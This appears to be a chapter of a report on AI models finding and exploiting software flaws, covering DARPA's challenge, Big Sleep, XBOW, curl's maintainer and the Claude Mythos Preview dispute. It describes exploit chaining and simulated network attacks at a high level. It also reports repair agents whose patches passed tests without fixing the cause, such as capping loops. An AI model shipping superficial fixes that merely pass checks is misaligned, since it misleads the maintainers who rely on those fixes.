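Teams earned between 3 and 6 points for a patch, between 1 and 2 for an input that proved a bug by triggering it, and at most 1 for a correct verdict on a warning. They could gain up to 7 more by correctly grouping the proof, patch and warning for the same bug, or lose up to 7 by grouping them wrongly. Points fell by half as the deadline approached. The organisers set these values based on how much of a developer's time each result would save. They gave no points for an exploit that took control of the program.

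Patches also had to be correct, and *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked them by hand after the competition. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted bugs to two general-purpose repair agents. Many of the patches passed every automatic test, but experts who read them found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. When a program was stuck in an infinite loop, for instance, an agent would cap the number of repetitions instead of correcting the loop. The two highest-scoring finalists did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong.

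Team Atlanta won with 393 points, against 219 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to Team Atlanta's system staying online. One challenge used Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and filled about a terabyte of disk space, which probably brought down the systems of two of the strongest rivals. The challenges were often not very hard, and conventional fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 planted bugs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a team that ran standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

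### Discoveries in real software

Team Atlanta's discovery of a flaw in SQLite prompted Google to test its own AI agent, Big Sleep, on the same program. In November 2024 Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of vulnerability researchers, announced that Big Sleep had found a more serious flaw there. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

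The researchers gave Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems that might remain, because attackers often exploit variants of flaws that developers have already repaired. In the successful run, the agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, read one such change and flagged certain conditions in a database query that SQLite might mishandle. It tried to adapt an existing test, but the test needed a missing module. It then searched the code for a substitute and wrote a new query, which crashed the program.

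The bug came from a variable that SQLite used to hold the position of a column but sometimes set to −1 to mark a special case. One function did not handle the special case and used the −1 to calculate a position in memory, so it wrote data just outside the area set aside for it. The flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from, and the agent's explanation was vague until it had a crash to examine.

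Finding the SQLite flaw was closer to real discovery than finding any in the competition's small code changes, since nobody knew it existed. But it was one success in a well-chosen setting, and the researchers thought a fuzzer built for the same target would probably do at least as well. They reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release, so no ordinary users were exposed.

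Google announced another SQLite find in July 2025. Google's *A summer of security* says that only attackers had known about this flaw and that Big Sleep found it with the help of Google's threat intelligence. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) adds that it affected every version before 3.50.2. If Google is right, defenders stopped someone who was about to exploit the flaw. But attackers had found it first, and the intelligence gave Big Sleep a clue that an outsider reading the code wouldn't have had. Outsiders also can't easily check who else knew about a flaw.

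#### A kernel flaw and a general model

Big Sleep is a specialised agent with a debugger and other tools. In May 2025, by contrast, the security researcher Sean Heelan used o3, a general model that OpenAI sold to the public, to find a zero-day in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files with other machines. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, stresses that he used no scaffold and gave the model no tools.

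Two connections to the server can share the same record of a logged-in user. When one connection logs off, the kernel deletes the record, but the other may still be using it. Each piece of code looks reasonable in isolation, so a reader has to imagine both connections running at once to see the problem. Heelan, quoted by Willison (2025) in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, says he knew of no earlier public discussion of a model finding a flaw of this kind. Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* makes the broader and riskier claim that this was the first time an AI had found a security flaw in software as complex as the kernel.

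He was already auditing ksmbd when he gave o3 about 12,000 lines of it, so an expert had chosen where to look. The model was also unreliable. It found a different, known flaw in ksmbd in 8 of 100 runs, according to a social media post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-37899*, though the post is weak evidence. At that rate, if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds the flaw is 1 − 0.92^*n*, which is 57% for 10 runs and 90% for 28. Running the model 28 times is easier than reading 28 answers without knowing which of them, if any, is right.

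#### XBOW's ranking

XBOW, a start-up, faced this problem on a larger scale. Its AI system tests websites for flaws, and in 2025 the company entered it on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for a reward. The system reached first place in the US ranking. In August, *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) claimed that the system had reached first place worldwide and that this proved AI could match human security research.

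The numbers in XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* support a more modest claim. Of nearly 1,060 reports, companies had resolved 130 and accepted another 303 without resolving them, together about 41%. Another 208 were duplicates, and 209 were "informative", meaning they didn't call for a repair. XBOW says companies confirmed every submission as a real problem they could act on, but its own breakdown contradicts this. Some of the rejected reports may still describe real flaws, because companies exclude certain types of flaw from their programmes and a duplicate may describe a real flaw that someone else reported first.

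People also did part of the work. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop in *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting* that a person has to choose the target. HackerOne's rules also required staff to check each report before submission. XBOW built separate software to pick out promising targets among hundreds of thousands. XBOW probably ranked so high partly because its system can scan thousands of websites at once, which a person can't do.

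XBOW's most useful lesson is that a model's claim to have found a flaw needs independent checking. Its engineers wrote separate programs to test many of these claims. If the system reported that it could run its own code in visitors' browsers, for example, a program opened the page in a browser and checked whether the code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on XBOW, said he hoped he had given his audience "good reasons not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability" (NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*).

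### False alarms

A detector can catch most flaws and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which 5 are flawed. The detector catches 80% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 10% of the 995 sound ones. It therefore raises 4 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so fewer than 4% of the alarms that reach the program's maintainer are real.

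In general, if a share *p* of functions is flawed, the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

P(flaw | alarm) = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.005, false alarms far outnumber real ones. If the detector caught all 5 flaws but still flagged 10% of the sound functions, less than 5% of its alarms would be real. If it still caught only 4 flaws but flagged 1% of the sound functions, it would raise about 14 alarms, 29% of them real. This is why a program that tests each claim can help more than a model that finds more flaws.

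Someone other than the person running the detector may have to deal with its mistakes. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainer in the example works 26 hours for every real flaw. A stranger hoping for a reward can generate all 104 reports in an afternoon and loses nothing when 100 of them are wrong.

#### How curl's maintainer changed his mind

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data-transfer program that he thinks may be installed 30 billion times, in everything from phones to cars. Starting in 2019, the project paid people who reported vulnerabilities. Stenberg recalls in *The pressure*, a May 2026 post, that his writing about AI reports went from complaints about stupid models to "high quality chaos".

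Stenberg was already annoyed by AI-generated bug reports at the beginning of 2024, when he wrote a post sarcastically titled "The I in LLM stands for intelligence". One report, from December 2023, described a memory flaw in good English and even proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times, did not find the flaw, and spent part of the day questioning the reporter before closing the case. He argued that bad reports are worse when they look convincing, because they take longer to reject. He had not yet seen a good example of AI finding security problems, but he expected better tools to appear.

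For a while the reports to curl got worse. In earlier years more than 15% had turned out to be vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. That is close to the rate in the example above, but only by coincidence, since real reporters also invent things and copy each other, and Stenberg thought that human reports had got worse too. Curl was also unusual, because the number of reports to comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails stayed flat or fell slightly.

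Stenberg tried several remedies. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. But Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish press report that Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

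The reports began to change around March 2026. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg said their quality was higher than ever. That autumn he wrote that worthless AI reports had "practically gone" since the spring, and that he no longer called AI reports slop because they were typically accurate. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* reviews 45 findings that Anthropic's automated scanner reported as vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and four were not bugs, including one where the suggested change would have created the flaw it was meant to prevent.

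Of the vulnerabilities the scanner reported, 89% were not vulnerabilities, but only 9% required no fix. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that the scanner labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. An Anthropic researcher using the same service had also reported one of the worst curl flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine under rare conditions. The maintainers now have fewer bad reports to reject and more real problems to fix, and Stenberg says they are close to the limit of what they can handle.

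Stenberg fits none of the three camps. He complained about AI reports for two years, then said publicly that they had improved. Few members of the camps have had to revise their views in public this way.

### Defensive advantage or rising capability

The three camps set out their predictions in essays published after the semifinal and Big Sleep's first find, but before the August 2025 final. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to Google's AI-assisted fuzzers as a sign that AI would help defenders. Dean forecast that AI's score on Cybench would double to 80% during 2025, and Buterin expected developers to run strong bug finders on every new version before release.

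The final supports Buterin in one respect. The finalists found 22 planted bugs that conventional fuzzing had missed, and 15 of them were in proposed changes, so language models were most useful while developers could still reject the code. Big Sleep's first SQLite find is a real-world example, because the developers fixed the flaw before it reached a release. Defenders' advantage is smaller in older code that people already run, and attackers can also read proposed changes in open-source projects.

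DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, drew a broader conclusion, saying that the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". The competition couldn't test this, because nobody in it was attacking. Organisers awarded up to 6 points for a patch and none for an exploit, so the teams built systems that were good at patching. Under different rules, they might have built good attack tools with the same models, since an input that crashes a program is a starting point for both a patch and an exploit. The finalists also had to publish their systems, so attackers can download them.

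To test for a defensive advantage, organisers would have to give attackers and defenders the same models and code, then measure whether users installed the repair before the exploit worked. The final measured only the first part of the defenders' work. Patches took 45 minutes on average, which is fast, but administrators did not have to install them.

Leaving the scoring aside, a pessimist could point to the rise from 37% to 86% in a single year, and part of that rise must be real. Finalists solved problems that random inputs can't solve, for example by reading the code to learn what a valid PDF file looks like and then building a malicious one. But the two rounds were different tests, so the percentages don't show how much of the improvement came from better models. In the semifinal, a system ran in a restricted environment and had to trigger a bug itself before it could score for repairing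 it. In the final, teams managed their own computers, used a standard testing framework and had three practice rounds first. The organisers also filled several projects with easy-to-find bugs because they wanted to test repair in those projects.

Even a clean measurement would do little to decide between the camps, since all three expected AI to get better at finding bugs. Dean had made a numerical forecast of how a single model would do on a different set of problems. The final's scores look similar to his forecast, but the competition's systems combined several models with fuzzers and years of engineering.

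XBOW's results are more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument relies on defenders having deeper access to the systems they test. On HackerOne, XBOW examined live websites from the outside, as a criminal would, with no source code or inside knowledge, and companies still accepted more than 400 of its reports. Inside access would presumably have helped it find more, so defenders may keep an advantage, but outsiders can evidently find many bugs without it.

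## Turning bugs into working attacks: the dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could turn the flaws it found into working attacks. The AI Cyber Challenge had awarded no points for such attacks, and most discoveries in 2024 and 2025 ended with a crash and a bug report. Much of the argument about Mythos Preview comes from people treating finding a flaw and exploiting it as one skill.

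A crash is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but an exploit has to make the program do one particular thing. An exploit developer first turns the flaw into a primitive, a small, repeatable ability such as reading memory that should be out of reach. Because modern systems have several layers of protection, the developer usually has to combine primitives, often from different flaws, into a chain that works from start to finish. Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could both build primitives and chain them together.

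Many flaws never become exploits. Carlini and colleagues describe three of the model's discoveries at length, and none led to a takeover. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets a stranger crash a machine over the network. Carlini and colleagues thought a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses, would be hard to exploit. The model failed to produce a working exploit for the third flaw, which was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart.

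Every step of an exploit chain has to work, so modest gains at each step produce a large gain overall. Suppose an exploit has five steps and a model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others. It completes the exploit with probability *q*^5, which is about 1% when *q* is 40% and about 73% when *q* is 94%. A model that succeeds a little more than twice as often at each step therefore completes about 70 times as many exploits.

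### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, used flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Mozilla had already repaired them in the next version. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in another 29 attempts. The test setup lacked Firefox's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

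Mowshowitz gives success rates for exploiting flaws of 72.4% for Mythos Preview, under 1% for Opus 4.6 and zero for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. His rates for finding flaws are 83%, 14% and 4%. The exploitation rates probably come from the Firefox test, where Mythos Preview had 181 full successes and Opus 4.6 had two. With 250 attempts each, those would be 72.4% and 0.8%. The finding rates may come from the same test, since adding Mythos Preview's 29 partial successes gives 84%, close to his 83%. If so, they measure at least partial success at exploiting flaws, because the models in that test were working on flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found.

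A second test better shows how much the models differ at finding bugs. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst failure each run causes, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one in tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers and a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

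The model therefore caused about twice as many simple crashes as its predecessors, which had never reached the top tier. Still, it succeeded in ten of 7,000 runs, or one in 700. The 72% rate in the Firefox test applies to flaws that were already known, so it doesn't show how often the model can find a flaw in an arbitrary program and use it to take control.

Searching for flaws was cheap by the standards of professional security work. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which produced several dozen other findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Searching FFmpeg cost about $10,000. One exploit for published flaws in Linux took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic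 engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

Anthropic's largest claim was that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Developers had patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities it found when Anthropic published, so outsiders could examine very few of them. Contractors who reviewed 198 reports by hand agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

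This is good evidence that the model rates severity much as experts do, but weaker evidence for the total. Anthropic hired the reviewers and sent them the most severe findings first, and the estimate for the remaining thousands holds only if those findings resemble the 198 reviewed. Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports. These will let it prove later that it had the documents in April, although Carlini and colleagues admit that a fingerprint would look just as convincing if the file were empty.

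### Tests by the UK government

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that does not sell AI models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level competition problems, which no model could solve before April 2025.

AISI also tested the model on a simulated corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so the models were closer in steps than in completed attacks, as in the five-step example.

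No defenders were watching the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody gave it a way in. It failed on a second simulation, of industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office computers it had to pass through first. However, the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), so an attacker with more money to spend might get further.

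Other models soon caught up. *How good is Mythos* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack twice and Mythos Preview three times, but treats the two models as tied on all of AISI's tests. That is reasonable, because two models with ten attempts each and the same 25% chance of success per attempt would get different counts about four times in five. Anthropic says its later Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development.

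| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits from known flaws (Carlini and colleagues) | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181, plus 29 partial |
| Crashes in the two lowest tiers, about 7,000 runs (Carlini and colleagues) | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Full control of a patched program, same runs (Carlini and colleagues) | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated corporate attack completed (AISI) | never | 3 of 10 attempts |
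| Average steps completed, out of 32 (AISI) | 16 | 22 |

### The case that Mythos was nothing special

AISLE, a Prague company of a few dozen people, has its own AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, answered Anthropic within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argues that small, cheap models can recognise the flaws Anthropic showcased, and that a well-designed system can make up for their weaknesses by choosing which code they examine and filtering out their mistakes. He adds that defenders need to find and fix flaws much more often than they need exploits. He concludes that a company's advantage comes much more from its system, and the security expertise built into it, than from the model.

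To show that small models can recognise the flaws, Fort isolated the faulty function from FreeBSD's file server, explained what it did, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small open-weight model worked out the whole problem and another worked out part of it, but a third, which had done very well on FreeBSD, labelled the OpenBSD code robust.

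Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part himself. Mythos Preview had searched a whole operating system, while Fort gave his models the relevant function and sometimes a hint about what to consider. A commenter called julia compared this to pulling a handful of hay containing the needle out of the haystack and giving it to a small child, who also finds the needle. Fort had acknowledged this limitation, writing that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

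Chase Brower raised a more damaging objection. He gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and repeated it with six models, three times each. They recognised the flawed code in all 18 runs but correctly called the repaired code safe in only 6 of 18. Three of the models reported a vulnerability in every run of both versions. Overall, the models were only 1.5 times as likely to report a vulnerability when the flaw was present as when it was absent, so their perfect score on FreeBSD is weak evidence that they understood the code.

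Fort replied that this was why the surrounding system matters, and he soon tested that claim as well. His *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model write a briefing on each file, search the file for flaws, and then recheck its findings over several rounds. Three open-weight models were run on both tests, with three runs in each condition, so their scores on the two can be compared.

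| Model | Finds the flaw in the isolated function | Clears the repaired function | Finds the flaw in the whole file, with scanner | Clears the repaired file, with scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the scanner, the three models cleared the repaired code in eight of nine runs, up from five, but found the flaw in only six, down from nine. This supports Fort's claim that a system can suppress false alarms. However, the comparison makes the scanner look better than it is, because a model counted as clearing the repaired code as long as it did not report this particular flaw, however many other false alarms it raised. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, reports an independent test of the same scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight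 models. The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw on a second try but buried it under false positives.

Fort is right that a developer can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what attackers could do with it, and attackers need exploits. Fort concedes that Mythos Preview stands apart at writing them. The small models he tested could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but when he described one practical obstacle, none of them found Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed others, which he did not test. In a later essay, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he says outright that he does not claim to match Mythos at writing exploits.

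Many people who shared Fort's findings left these qualifications out. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people cited the study as evidence for far more than it claimed. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, goes further than its article, which says Mythos may still be better at building exploits.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked on social media whether Anthropic had forgotten to run a control. Matt Shumer replied that Fort's models had been told where to look, and Marcus thanked him for the clarification, in an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces. Although Marcus had only asked a question, not made a claim, this was one of the few times in the dispute that a sceptic publicly accepted a correction.

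### Trials by outsiders

Several organisations tried Mythos Preview on code they knew well. XBOW, the start-up whose system had topped HackerOne's ranking, did so at Anthropic's invitation. It tested the model on old versions of open-source web applications with known flaws, and counted a success only when the model proved it could exploit the flaw. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could read the source code.

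Yet XBOW ranked the model's strengths in nearly the opposite order from Anthropic. Ziegler calls the model "extremely powerful" at auditing source code and good, but less powerful, at validating exploits. The rankings probably differ because the two companies mean different things by exploitation. Anthropic mostly tested memory errors in programs that the model could run and inspect freely. But whether an attacker can exploit a website often depends on how its owner has configured it, which the code alone does not show.

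XBOW also found that the model was expensive for what it did. Anthropic had said that it would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and on XBOW's benchmarks, giving another model more time was often cheaper. The model's judgement was also uneven. It correctly judged whether borderline scripts were safe to run on a live site 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6.

Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, tried Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories as part of Project Glasswing. Its experience matches Anthropic's account most closely. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains*, the company's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, said that earlier models had found similar individual bugs but had not finished chaining them together, so it remained unclear whether anyone could exploit them. Mythos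 Preview joined small flaws into working exploits and ran them to prove they were real.

The most disappointing result came from curl. Someone with access to Mythos used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the maintainers a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools.

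He also gave reasons not to generalise. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy bugs were gone. The report listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. And the scan only looked for flaws, so it could not test whether Mythos could turn them into working attacks, which had worried Anthropic most.

Fort later wrote that AISLE had found six more vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos had missed, so the low count does not show that curl had few left. One of the six was the oldest anyone has found in curl, and it was certainly in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument about finding flaws in C code that experts have already searched hard. Stenberg was not sceptical of AI in general, and in the same post he wrote that all modern models are good at finding security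 flaws and that projects which don't use them leave the flaws for attackers.

### Mowshowitz's challenge

Mowshowitz, who says he is not a cybersecurity expert, accepts that Opus 4.6 could have found some of the flaws Mythos found. He thinks the real change is in exploiting them, where he sees "a functional difference in kind". He believes Anthropic mainly because its competitors Google and Microsoft joined Project Glasswing and vouched for the model. He also argues that a lie would have come out within months, and that Anthropic had no incentive to lie, except perhaps at the margins.

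The last argument, that Anthropic had an incentive to exaggerate, is weak. Dawid Moczadło, whose team says it had found zero-days in the Linux kernel with GPT-5.4 and Opus, called the announcement "a great hype machine" for a company planning to go public. That incentive doesn't show that the capability is missing, but it is a reason to rely more on AISI and Cloudflare than on Anthropic.

Mowshowitz challenged those who thought older or smaller models could do as well as Mythos. He asked them to find new flaws as serious as those it had found, in similar time and on a similar budget, and to help repair them. Finding the same flaws again would not count, which rules out the work of Niels Provos. He replicated findings like those of Mythos by building a scaffold around Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

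Fort came closest to meeting it. He ran his scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using the smallest model OpenAI sold. The scan took ten hours. Together with a scan of OpenBSD and all his benchmarks, it cost less than $100. The FreeBSD scan left hundreds of candidates, and he and his coding assistants examined the 30 or 40 most promising. Fort reported several bugs to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one and began to repair it, while the project's security team was still investigating a memory flaw about 26 years old.

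He spent less than a hundredth of Anthropic's budget, and the flaws he found were new. It is doubtful that they were as serious as Anthropic's, since he produced no exploits. AISLE's commercial system later did better. Fort credits AISLE and Anthropic with three officially catalogued vulnerabilities each in FreeBSD. One of AISLE's allows an attacker on the local network to take over a machine. In OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, he credits AISLE with five in the April release and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had also reported. These tallies include only published flaws, and most of Anthropic's were still secret. Fort also gives no cost for AISLE's searches, so nobody can check whether they met the budget condition.

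This is a good answer to Mowshowitz on finding flaws, and it should lower confidence in the claim that only a model like Mythos could have found them. But nobody in the exchange matched Mythos's exploits with a small model, and Fort did not claim to.

Mowshowitz also wanted those who flatly disbelieved Anthropic to get credit if they turned out to be right, and to admit it if they were wrong. But he told his readers not to listen to sceptics "when Project Glasswing basically works and the internet survives". He said this beforehand, not as an excuse afterwards, but it makes his warning harder to test because the internet would also survive if Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. A year without major attacks would support him only if somebody could show that the repairs had prevented attacks.

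He thought the announcement mattered beyond hacking, because one of the stronger arguments against expecting further rapid progress had been that making models larger no longer improved them much. Mythos Preview, a larger model, had shown that it still did. That is a reason to revise views on a question where pessimists and their critics had expected different things.

### Grading AI 2027

Mowshowitz thought AI 2027 was looking "scarily on the nose accurate so far". He quoted a sarcastic post by a user called billy, who wrote that the scenario had predicted professional-level hacking and $26 billion in revenue for the leading company in May 2026, and that the world had superhuman hacking and $30 billion in revenue by April. Mowshowitz added that companies had begun to keep their best models from the public, as the scenario had also predicted.

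This is an informal grade from a sympathetic reader, and the model billy calls "superhuman" completed AISI's corporate attack in three of ten attempts. Dean's numbers allow a stricter check. He expected a perfect score on Cybench's competition problems by December 2026. Mowshowitz reports that by April Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of the hacking-competition tests Anthropic used, so progress on this type of problem was on schedule or somewhat early.

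Dean also forecast that by December 2026 the best AI would complete half of the tasks that take a team of five professionals five hours. The nearest equivalent is AISI's corporate attack, which is estimated to take 20 hours of human work. Dean's measure allows ten attempts at each problem, so three successes in ten would count as a pass. But he required the AI to cost no more than the people. Mowshowitz says the model costs $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. An attempt that used all 100 million tokens that AISI allowed would cost at least $2,500 without discounts, and ten attempts would cost at least $25,000. Twenty hours of an expert's time would probably cost less.

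Mythos Preview also failed on AISI's industrial simulation, and two tasks are far too few to estimate a 50% success rate. Up to 2026, the forecast can fairly be called roughly right about skill, though it may have been early or late by some months, depending on how strictly one applies the cost condition. The 40,000-fold growth that Dean expected in 2027 remained untested.

### Were fuzzers a fair precedent?

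Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent, calling them "superhuman" at detecting vulnerabilities. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask why the improvement from language models should require extraordinary government action when people adapted to fuzzers without any. They admit that an earlier transition was rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

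Anthropic made the same comparison when it announced the model. Carlini and colleagues also expect language models to help defenders more than attackers "eventually", but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term. Kapoor and Narayanan also see some short-term value in restricting access, so the two sides are closer than the argument over "normal" technology suggests. They differ mainly on how much holding a model back would help.

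The comparison has an obvious weakness, because fuzzers do not write exploits, and Kapoor and Narayanan discuss only detection. A fuzzer gives everyone the same result, an input that makes the program fail. The developer can often fix the flaw within days, but an attacker may need weeks of expert help to exploit it. Fuzzers favoured defenders partly because of this extra work, and a model that writes exploits does much of it for the attacker.

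Suppose a developer needs 5 days to repair a flaw and users need another 25 to install the repair, while an attacker starting from the same crash needs 40 days to write an exploit. The defenders finish with 10 days to spare. If a model cuts the attacker's time to 1 day, users are exposed for 29 days. Even if another model repaired the flaw instantly, users would be exposed for 24 days, because installing the repair would still take 25.

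Exploits also help defenders. At Cloudflare they separated real dangers from speculation, and curl's maintainers would have saved hours if every report had come with proof. Fort adds that defenders who fix individual flaws remove the parts attackers need to build exploit chains, even if the defenders couldn't have built a chain themselves. These are good points against the idea that exploit-writing helps only attackers, but attackers still don't lose the time they used to.

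It also matters who has the tool. Anyone could download fuzzers when they became defensive tools, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The first months of Project Glasswing therefore cannot show whether defenders would have gained more than attackers if the model had been available to everyone.

It is also unclear whether the supply of flaws will run out. Mowshowitz thinks good enough analysis might make a program permanently secure, but he presumes that each stronger model will find flaws the last one missed. The FFmpeg flaw fits that expectation, since years of heavy fuzzing had failed to find it. A reader of his blog replied that the AI-discovered flaws he had seen were local mistakes of familiar types, which enough work could eliminate. Stenberg likewise says that no AI has yet reported a new kind of vulnerability to curl, only new instances of old kinds.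 If that continues, the fuzzer precedent is a better guide than it looks, at least for maintained software.

The capability itself did not surprise d/acc proponents. Buterin had already conceded that strong bug finders would help attackers unless everyone had them. Fort does not write as a d/acc proponent, but he also argues for broad access: "You don't make software safer by hiding the tools that find its flaws."

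If Fort is right about finding flaws and Anthropic is right about exploiting them, defenders were in an unusually good position in April 2026, because anyone could search for flaws cheaply but very few people had a model that could turn them into attacks. That advantage was already shrinking by mid-May, when GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview on AISI's tests.

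## Repairing software: whether defenders can use a head start

A head start helps defenders only if they repair software before attackers catch up. In the seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AI found flaws in open-source software far faster than people fixed them. Companies that searched their own code did better.

### From a report to a protected machine

When an AI model reports a flaw, someone first has to check that it is real. Six outside security firms do most of this work for the flaws Anthropic finds in open-source software. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that a reviewer reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers.

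The maintainers then get time to repair the flaw in private. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers finish sooner. The delay lets users update before attackers can read about the flaw. Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still open, so the true average is probably longer.

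A patch may also take a while to reach users, who then have to install it. Pillow is a library that many Python programs use to handle images. On 16 October 2026 its developers fixed a critical flaw that could let a remote attacker run commands on a machine. Ten days later, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-112900 no Pillow* (2026), Debian 12 and 13, two releases of a widely used Linux system, still shipped the flawed version. Other components often include Pillow, so administrators may not know they have it. GitLab knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

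Many companies also run old versions of a library because a newer one might break their programs. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell programme rewrites each fix to suit the older version. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the two companies found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries through the programme. They did not name the libraries or rate the flaws, so outsiders cannot judge how much the work matters. Anyone outside the programme has to wait for the public release.

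### Project Glasswing's record

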